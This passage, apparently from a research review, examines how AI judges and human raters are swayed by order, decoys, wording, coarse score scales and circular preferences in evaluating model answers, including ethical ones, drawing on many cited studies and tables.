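Absolute judgments can also change with the question, even though people judge only one action at a time. In another experiment on the poster, Landy and colleagues asked some people whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50. On average, they said yes in 4.0 of six dilemmas. The researchers asked others how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their answers implied a yes in 5.6 of the six.

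### When a third option changes the choice

A choice between two options can also depend on a third that hardly anyone wants. Suppose that after a disaster, rescue plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. On average, the two plans would save almost the same number of people. A third plan with a 40% chance of saving 22 is clearly worse than A, but adding it makes people more likely to choose A. Adding a plan that is clearly worse than B instead makes them more likely to choose B. Psychologists call the inferior option a decoy.

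Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, found this effect in several kinds of ethical decision. They first tested rescue plans with the same probabilities and values as an older gambling study, and the results were nearly identical. In the gambling study, people had changed their choice when the decoy changed in about 15% to 20% of pairs of questions. Hao and Lewis then tested conflicts between the interests of different people or groups, including some whose features were described without numbers. The effect varied in strength, partly because people disagreed about how to rank the features.

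This is the clearest evidence that comparison can distort a moral choice, because adding an inferior plan gives no moral reason to prefer A to B. It also conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one item to another do not depend on a third. A rater who ranks several answers at once might see a decoy, but one who sees only two answers will not.

### Which verdict deserves trust

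Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot to fit the task. If so, people may have no settled opinion for a better format to reveal, though one format could still help them judge more carefully than another.

The best evidence that comparison helps comes from a direct test of consistency. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged each case in five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, people gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. They then judged the cases again in one of three ways. The researchers added up the differences between each person's paired answers and measured how far the total fell in the second round.

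| Second round | Average fall in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time again | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases together | 38% | 52% |
| Both cases together, with a prompt to check for consistency | 48% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together made people's judgments more consistent, although much of the improvement came from judging the cases again. The prompt, which showed people their earlier answers, had no statistically significant extra effect on the total. Without the prompt, people left their answers unchanged for a quarter of the inconsistent pairs when they saw the cases together. Some people may also have matched their answers because two similar cases on one screen made the purpose of the experiment obvious.

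Consistency is valuable, but it does not make a judgment right. Someone who condemns one of two equivalent lies and excuses the other can become consistent by excusing both. In the trolley experiments, joint evaluation pushed people towards one of two opposite but consistent positions, either being willing to kill to save more lives or refusing to kill at all.

Hiring decisions provide better evidence that comparison can improve a verdict, because hiring has a clearer standard. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe an experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which people hired candidates for tasks. They favoured men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones when they evaluated candidates separately, but chose on performance when they evaluated them together. In the charity study, people also gave more weight to the lives saved when they compared the options, and most donors would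 presumably accept saving lives as the purpose of their gift.

However, comparison may favour whatever is easiest to compare. Sunstein (2023) argues in *Deciding Inconsistently* that joint evaluation can give some features too much weight. A shopper comparing two televisions side by side might pay extra for a difference in picture quality that nobody would notice at home. In an AI evaluation, a rater might prefer an answer with five warnings to one with two, even though the user needed only those two.

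The moral studies are open to this objection because comparison mostly increased the influence of numbers. Lemli and Landy always gave survival as a percentage and suffering in words, so their results cannot show whether people shifted towards the more important consideration or just the one with a number. They suggest repeating the experiment with suffering given as a score out of ten.

The trolley results have a similar weakness. In joint evaluation, people largely abandoned the distinction between using a man's death as a means and causing a death as a side effect. Barak-Corren and colleagues think comparing cases makes people look for a principle they can put into words, and earlier research had found that few people can state this distinction. But a principle that is hard to state may still be correct, and philosophers have defended this one at length. People may have dropped the distinction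 because they realized it was mistaken, or because they couldn't explain it quickly in an online experiment.

Whether to trust the joint verdict therefore depends on what the second case made easier to see. If it revealed that an answer left out a danger, the joint verdict is probably better informed. If it only made one answer look thorough beside a shorter one, the verdict from separate evaluation may be sounder. Asking raters why they changed their minds would help distinguish these situations, although they would favour reasons that are easy to state.

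### Models asked for their own moral choices

AI models' verdicts can also shift between formats. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models' cultural preferences in hiring rather than their ethical judgments. The models either stated a preference between two job applicants' cover letters, which expressed opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism, or rated each letter independently. On three of six cultural dimensions, the change of format significantly altered which values the models favoured. Asking for reasons before the rating usually had a larger effect.

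Other researchers ask models directly about moral priorities, usually by forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about every pair of the 11 countries in that research. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

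Khan and colleagues take this as a warning against treating forced choices as deeply held biases. The neutral answers are ambiguous too, since GPT-4o may value the lives equally, or it may have learned in training to avoid ranking nationalities while still leaning one way. The ranking under forced choice was probably not just a position effect, because the researchers asked about each pair in both directions. The neutral reply fairly describes what users will see if a model only answers questions, but a slight leaning could matter if the model has to allocate scarce aid, and the forced answers might be an early sign of it.

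Neutral answers are common beyond this example. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. The models first compared values in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. The researchers ranked each model's values by its choices. When the abstract questions allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", the models gave one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

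The available options strongly affected whether models seemed to act on their stated values. When every question forced a choice, the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct's stated values and the values its choices implied was about 0.2. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and ranked the values using only the non-neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Apparently many of the forced answers had been close to guesses, and removing them left the model's firmer priorities.

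Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and the researchers excluded neutral answers from the rankings, which left few choices to rank those models' values by. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models' actions contradicted their values.

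Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future analyses include neutral answers instead of discarding them, much as Davidson's formula includes ties. An evaluation could also ask each question twice, first with a neutral option to see whether the model states a preference, and then without one to see which option it chooses when it has to pick one.

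## How do order, style and coarse scales mislead judges?

Swapping the order of two answers can sometimes change an AI judge's verdict, even when the question, the answers and the permitted verdicts stay the same. If an evaluation always shows one model's answers first, it may favour or penalise that model on every prompt, and collecting more verdicts won't correct the error.

### The answer that comes first

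Suppose model A gives the better answer to 60% of prompts and model B to the other 40%. An AI judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of cases, regardless of quality, and the better answer in the rest. If A always comes first, it wins that 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, for a total of 72%. If A always comes second, it wins only 42%.

| How the judge sees the answers | A wins | B wins | Tie |
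|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| B always first | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Random order | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Both orders, with a tie if the verdict changes | 42% | 28% | 30% |

Randomising the order gives neither model an advantage, but position still determines 30% of the verdicts, which pulls A's win rate from 60% towards 50%. Judging every pair in both orders exposes the bias. In the affected cases, the judge picks whichever model comes first, and the researchers record a tie. A wins 42 of the remaining 70 comparisons, which is the correct 60%.

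With real judges, position probably matters most when two answers are close, so dropping the ties recorded when a verdict changes with answer order may exaggerate the better model's lead. These ties are also ambiguous, because the judge may have seen no difference or may have let position override a difference it could see. Researchers who keep the verdicts from both orders can at least separate these ties from the ones the judge declared itself.

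Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of order bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 general questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, but this fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so much of its bias came from the label "Assistant A". They recommended counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers are swapped.

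Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues warn that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy, and that the examples might introduce new biases.

### Position bias in judgments about values

Chang and colleagues measured position bias in AI judges deciding which of two answers better fitted a written list of values. Five inexpensive models judged each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. In one version, the judge discussed both answers and chose between them in a single response. In the other, it first wrote a separate reflection on each answer, as in the main EigenBench rankings.

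The table shows how often each judge picked the first answer in both orders, how often it picked the second in both orders, and how often its preferences formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Each cell gives the figure without separate reflections, then the figure with them.

| Judge | Always the first answer | Always the second answer | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% → 2% | 40% → 26% | 11% → 6% |
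| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% → 5% | 7% → 10% | 5% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% → 13% | 18% → 2% | 7% → 3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 42% → 24% | 3% → 3% | 15% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% → 17% | 4% → 2% | 7% → 3% |

Separate reflections reduced the average share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts from 32% to 21%, and the average rate of cycles from 9% to 4%. Both rates would probably be lower if the judges could declare ties.

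Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer and GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first, so no single correction for position bias would suit every judge. The direction of the bias reversed for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku when the judge wrote separate reflections, so a team that changes its judging procedure needs to measure the bias again.

### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

Some verdicts change when a researcher asks again, because AI models normally choose their words partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The tasks ranged from coding to roleplay, and the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality.

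On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. The median across pairs was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge departed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time on eight of the 29 pairs. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini did so 56% of the time. The rate could exceed 50% because the judge could choose A, B or a tie.

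Only two of the tasks concerned ethics, too few to show whether moral comparisons are less stable than others. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on either, while GPT-4.1-mini departed from its usual verdict 27% of the time.

Turning off the deliberate randomness reduced the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests.

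The paper also concludes that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, because answer A won the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs. This is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini itself wrote every answer A, and GPT-4o wrote every answer B, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. If the order was random, as the paper states, position could not explain why answer A kept winning.

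Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces randomness. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and it took a majority of 11 to reach 95%. Repetition doesn't correct a constant bias, such as always preferring the first answer, so half the repetitions should present the answers in the opposite order.

### Order effects among philosophers

Order also affects people's moral judgments, even when they are experts and rate one case at a time. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair consisted of trolley cases, in which someone saves five people either by diverting a boxcar towards one person ("switch") or by pushing a heavy man in front of it ("push"). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good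 to extremely morally bad.

People who saw the push case first tended to condemn pushing and flipping the switch about equally. Those who saw the switch case first were more willing to accept flipping the switch but still condemned pushing, and only about half of them rated the two actions the same. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

The order of the cases even influenced the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. The researchers asked whether killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. It is worse under the doctrine of double effect, which would justify judging the push more harshly. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first agreed, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. When the order of a second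 pair of cases pushed in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

A larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested whether careful thought reduces order effects in 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

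These were absolute judgments, so answers scored separately can still influence each other's scores. Raters may try to stay consistent with their earlier scores. Researchers can avoid this with an AI judge by starting a new conversation for each answer. With human raters, they can give each person a different order, which spreads the effect across the answers but leaves it in each person's scores.

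In the larger study, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Philosophers' choices also depended substantially on whether the options were worded in terms of lives saved or deaths, although the outcomes were identical.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

AI judges are also sensitive to wording. Tripathi and colleagues had four judges from the Llama and Qwen families compare pairs of answers to general questions. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more confident, to use longer and more complicated language, or to flatter the user, changing only the tone and keeping any factual mistakes. They counted a flip when the judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer.

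| Rewrite | Flips in direct comparison | Flips in separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges did not do consistently better. Verdicts in direct comparisons flipped in 33% of cases for the smallest Llama model and 38% for a model over twenty times its size. Position bias is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results.

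Some flips in this experiment may have been justified, because a rewrite could improve an answer and the questions had no answer key. A second experiment used formatting instructions, which made it clear which answer was better. One answer followed three instructions, and the other broke one, two or all three. With the original wording, direct comparison and scoring both usually identified the better answer. After a model made the worse answer sound more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed. When both answers followed every instruction, the correct result was a tie, but direct comparison often favoured the restyled answer.

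Padding can also mislead judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each judged the padded answer better in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9%.

None of these experiments concerned ethics, but style could be an even greater problem there, because no simple program can check whether moral advice is sound in the way one can check whether an answer has three paragraphs. Suppose the seller of the car with faulty brakes asks whether "sold as seen" makes it acceptable not to mention the brakes. One answer says confidently that the buyer takes on all responsibility and praises the seller for being conscientious. Another says the phrase might not excuse hiding a danger and advises the seller to mention the brakes. A judge swayed by confidence and praise could prefer the first answer, although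 its advice is worse.

Flattery, which was irrelevant in the formatting experiment, can itself be a fault in an ethical answer, because praise may encourage someone to do wrong. A confident answer can also mislead if it hides disagreement among thoughtful people. A judge that rewards either style may therefore reward something it should penalise.

However, tone can also be part of what makes an answer good. A reply to a grieving person may be kind mainly because of its wording, and rewriting it to sound authoritative would make it less kind. A version of the experiment that tests ethical judgments would need rewrites that change the style without changing the moral quality. Evaluators should also specify in the rubric when tone counts.

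### When most scores tie

The strongest evidence in favour of direct comparison comes from best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one to use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100 for general quality. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time, which left the choice between them random. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

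The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all prompts and answers, which is the usual way to measure agreement. But much of that correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor. Among answers to the same prompt, which is what matters when choosing one of them, the correlation was 0.27.

The same judge then compared 7,000 pairs directly, with ties still allowed.

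| Result on the same pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the judge had given both answers the same score although the reference ratings favoured one. When it compared the two directly, it picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. This figure was 66% when the reference ratings were close and 94% when they were far apart. The judge could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the overall results look somewhat better than they would on similar answers alone.

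The advantage did not carry over to a stricter test with four answers per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, comparing all six pairs achieved 12% of the possible improvement, while scoring each answer separately achieved 26%. With GPT-5, the figures were 69% and 80%. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. The tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, so the size of each gap is uncertain, but the results show that a method can work for two answers and may not work for four.

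A finer scale would probably not have prevented the ties, since GPT-5 already had 101 possible scores and did not use most of them. Averaging repeated scores reduced ties more effectively. In a test on 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time when the judge scored each answer once, and 29% of the time when the researcher averaged five scores. But accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many ties were broken wrongly.

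Yagubyan found that scores clustered near the top of a ten-point scale, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets of answers. The average gap between the answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can create winners where no real difference exists. That may be true of some pairs, but averaging 50 scores for each answer reduces the typical random error in the gap to about 0.12 points. The 0.36-point gap is three times that, so it may well reflect a small but real preference.

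### Are scores robust or just insensitive?

If scores often hide real differences, they may also hide the effects of style. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings of two answers are 5.6 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale, which it rounds to 6 and 5. A flattering rewrite then raises the worse answer from 5.4 to 5.7. The rewritten answer now wins in direct comparison, which counts as a flip, but the rounded scores only tie at 6. Flattery influenced the judge equally in both formats.

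This could explain some of the gap between 35% and 9% in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, but it is unclear how much because they counted ties only in the formatting test. Insensitivity cannot explain everything, since the answer that followed the instructions in that test still scored higher after the other became more assertive.

The researchers ranked six models from the judges' verdicts and then made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores. But the greater stability of the score-based ranking doesn't show that it was accurate. It had originally put GPT-4 among the bottom three, although GPT-4 was one of the most capable models in the group.

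Pairs in which the worse answer looks better provide a clearer test. A judge that cannot tell the answers apart should be right about half the time, and one that favours the better-looking answer should be right less often. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 1,131 ordinary pairs and 319 pairs of this kind, in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked impressive but did not. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

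| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with scores than with direct comparison, apparently because its scores were insensitive. It chose the wrong answer in nearly two out of three direct comparisons, while its scores were little better than guessing. GPT-4o mini's scores were right 78% of the time, so scoring did make it less prone to deception than direct comparison. For GPT-4o, the two methods differed by only about two points.

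All four judges did better with direct comparison on the ordinary pairs. Tied scores partly explain this, because a tie counted as wrong whenever people had preferred one of the answers. But comparison was also about 4 to 12 points better on a separate set of 358 pairs, for which the researchers calculated finer scores from the probabilities the judge assigned to each number. The better format therefore depends on how often the worse answer is also the more attractive one.

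### Judging each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues examined 100 of the wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it then chose. In one task, the user asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. GPT-3.5 Turbo praised the list for its breadth and chose it when comparing the two answers, but when it evaluated the list alone, it objected that the user had asked for a single example.

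The researchers' method, PRePair, builds on this difference. The judge writes a short evaluation of each answer in a separate request, without seeing the other answer, then uses both evaluations to choose between the answers.

On deceptive pairs, PRePair raised the accuracy of direct comparison from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o mini. The gain was about three points for GPT-4 and 0.3 points for GPT-4o, so the method may matter less for stronger judges. On ordinary pairs, accuracy stayed about the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and fell by about three points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. All four were still more accurate with PRePair than with separate scores.

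The improvement depended on hiding the other answer. When the judge evaluated each answer in turn but could see both, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 38% accuracy on deceptive pairs and GPT-4o mini 69%. Asking for ordinary reasoning about both answers before the verdict made all four judges less accurate than asking for a verdict alone. In EigenBench's test, judges that discussed both answers in one response were also less consistent than those that wrote separate reflections. Neither result shows that separate evaluation makes moral verdicts more accurate, because EigenBench's test concerned values but measured consistency, and Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy at judging whether answers followed instructions.

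PRePair needs two extra requests for each new pair of answers, one to evaluate each answer, but a project can reuse the evaluations. If eight models answer one prompt, eight evaluations are enough for all 28 comparisons. The evaluations are also absolute judgments, so researchers keep a record of any fault that both answers share.

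## What happens when ethical preferences run in a circle?

A ranking requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, the three form a cycle, and no ranking fits all the verdicts. Biased or careless judges can produce cycles, but so can careful judges when the answers have different virtues.

### Three answers and no winner

Imagine that a user plans to leave a steady job to become a singer, sends a model some weak recordings and asks what it thinks. Answer A says sympathetically that the singing is well below a professional standard and tells the user not to resign. Answer B warmly praises the recordings and suggests resigning soon. Answer C says curtly that the recordings "need work" and leaves the decision to the user. A judge might rank them like this:

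| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs on honesty, kindness and autonomy, and prefers whichever answer is better on most of these criteria. B beats A on kindness and autonomy, C beats B on honesty and autonomy, and A beats C on honesty and kindness. The judge applied the same rule each time and made no mistake, but every answer loses to one of the others. A developer who kept replacing the current answer with one the judge preferred would go from A to B to C and back to A.

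The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a circular preference. Say the judge compares each pair 100 times and occasionally slips, so that the answer ahead on two criteria wins 90 times. Each answer then has 90 wins against one rival and 10 against the other, or 100 wins out of 200. Fitting the model means choosing ratings that make each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. Here equal ratings do that, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the real figures are 90% and 10%. More comparisons would not fix this. The ratings would be the same if every pair had split evenly, so a leaderboard can't distinguish a circle from a three-way tie.

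Reward models that give each answer a single number have the same limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences, while their alternative was almost always right. It gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest case, two numbers define an arrow on a flat surface, and the log-odds that answer *i* beats answer *j* are

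|*v*ᵢ| |*v*ⱼ| sin *θ*,

where |*v*ᵢ| and |*v*ⱼ| are the lengths of the arrows and *θ* is the angle from *i*'s arrow to *j*'s. Three arrows of length 1.6, each 120 degrees from the next, reproduce the 90% cycle. The arrows predict every verdict correctly, but they don't show which answer to use.

### Cycles from a noisy or biased judge

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair among three responses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often two AI judges break transitivity on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, so the results concern overall quality, not ethics.

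The judges gave a probability that one answer was better, and the researchers averaged it over both orders of the answers. They then measured the share of instructions on which the three verdicts broke transitivity, and how far each probability was from the one that the other two imply under Bradley-Terry. For example, if a judge gives A only a 55% chance of being better than C when its other two verdicts imply 90%, there is no cycle, but the second measure still shows the gap.

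| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, non-transitive | GPT-4-Turbo, deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo, non-transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity about twice as often when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo broke it at a rate close to chance whatever the gaps in quality, probably because the order of the responses largely determined its verdicts. Swapping that order changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Position bias does not explain every cycle, since GPT-4-Turbo produced some even when the swap changed none of its preferences.

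Some common remedies increased non-transitivity. Asking the judge to reason step by step did so while reducing position bias, and allowing ties increased both. Judging each pair in both orders helped the stronger judge, with reductions of 17% to 44% compared with a random order.

AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed opponent, so non-transitive preferences can make its rankings depend on which opponent is used. In the singer example, B comes first when the opponent is A, C when it is B, and A when it is C. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models against each of the 20 in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list, and an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two lists. Some of this instability may come from ordinary noise, which would also change the ranks of closely matched models. The researchers found no complete cycles between models after averaging over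 all the instructions.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. A smaller version compares each new model only with opponents of similar strength, about five on a leaderboard of 20. A round robin stops the choice of opponent from deciding the ranking, but it doesn't remove cycles, so the three singer answers still tie after each has been compared with the other two.

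Even when few triples are cyclic, many prompts can have at least one cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, one judge produced cycles for two thirds of the documents. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives a likely reason. The comparisons behind most inconsistencies often matter least for recovering the ranking.

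A low cycle rate is also weak evidence of a good judge. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small models choose repeatedly which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. They measured each model's consistency as

*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of cyclic triples and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Llama was the most consistent on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the whole procedure. A judge who always favoured the person whose name came first in the alphabet would score a perfect 1.

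Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to reduce cycles by cleaning the data used to train AI judges. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 models' answers to general prompts, and looked for groups of answers connected by cycles. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted this ranking, which removed about a fifth of the data. A small judge trained on the rest left 50.5% of answers in cycles, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Removing a random fifth had little effect. These percentages are much higher than those of Xu and colleagues because they count answers instead of triples, and because ties can help complete a cycle.

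Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so the judge became more consistent but not much more accurate. The filter also treats every cycle as a sign of poor data. It could discard careful verdicts if applied to the singer answers.

### Several criteria in one judge

Repeated comparisons won't remove a cycle like the one in the singer example. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects decide different comparisons.

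In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cycles in test results for accuracy, speed and brevity. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of measures, so this shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most comparisons are cyclic.

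Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two existing ones. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 but fell behind when the researchers added Llama 2, even though neither model's results had changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a coherent overall ranking while also preserving unanimous preferences, ordering each pair independently of the other options, and preventing any one criterion from always deciding.

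The theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but some combinations don't produce a cycle. Majorities cannot cycle if the answers fit on a line, such as from most cautious to most permissive, and each criterion has a favourite point on it and ranks answers lower the further they are from that point. With three answers, no criterion then ranks the middle one last. In the singer example, each answer comes last on one criterion, so no such line exists.

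The evidence closest to ethics is in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven models repeatedly chose which of two people a runaway car should kill, with the pairs drawn from 50 characters from the Moral Machine experiment. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

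The researchers tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain such choices. If it could, a model that picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* at least half the time should pick *i* over *k* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent orderings. For example, a judge who ranked the singer answers by honesty a third of the time, by kindness a third and by autonomy a third would produce the same cycle, with every pair splitting 67% to 33%. This account generally predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ordering did. However, different orderings do not necessarily represent different moral outlooks. Explaining some models' answers about which of two cities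 was larger also took more than one ordering, and the extra orderings reflected confusion about particular cities. Gemma 4 31B also broke the rule, but a single ordering was enough to account for its moral choices, so switching does not explain its inconsistencies.

### Consistent people, circular majorities

A cycle can also arise among three people who each care about only one of the three criteria, one about honesty, one about kindness and one about autonomy. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this paradox in 1785. More careful raters would not remove the cycle, because no individual has made an error.

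A Condorcet cycle can arise only in a group where no single ranking has a majority. When Chawla and colleagues analysed human choices in the same car dilemmas, 59% fitted an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% fitted one that protects doctors and executives at their expense, and 15% fitted a third. If people followed these orderings exactly, the largest group would decide every pair, so no cycle could arise and a pooled ranking would not reflect the minority's view at all.

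Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a single score per answer can match the majority's preferences only when there is no Condorcet cycle, assuming no pair is exactly tied. When they randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. With many answers, at least one cycle becomes almost certain.

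That last result assumes that people draw their rankings independently and that chance plays a large part in each one. Raters who agree that some answers are plainly bad will produce fewer cycles. A cycle may also be harmless if it lies below the top answer. If most people preferred a fourth answer to each of A, B and C, it would be the clear winner despite the cycle among them.

### Reporting a mixture of models

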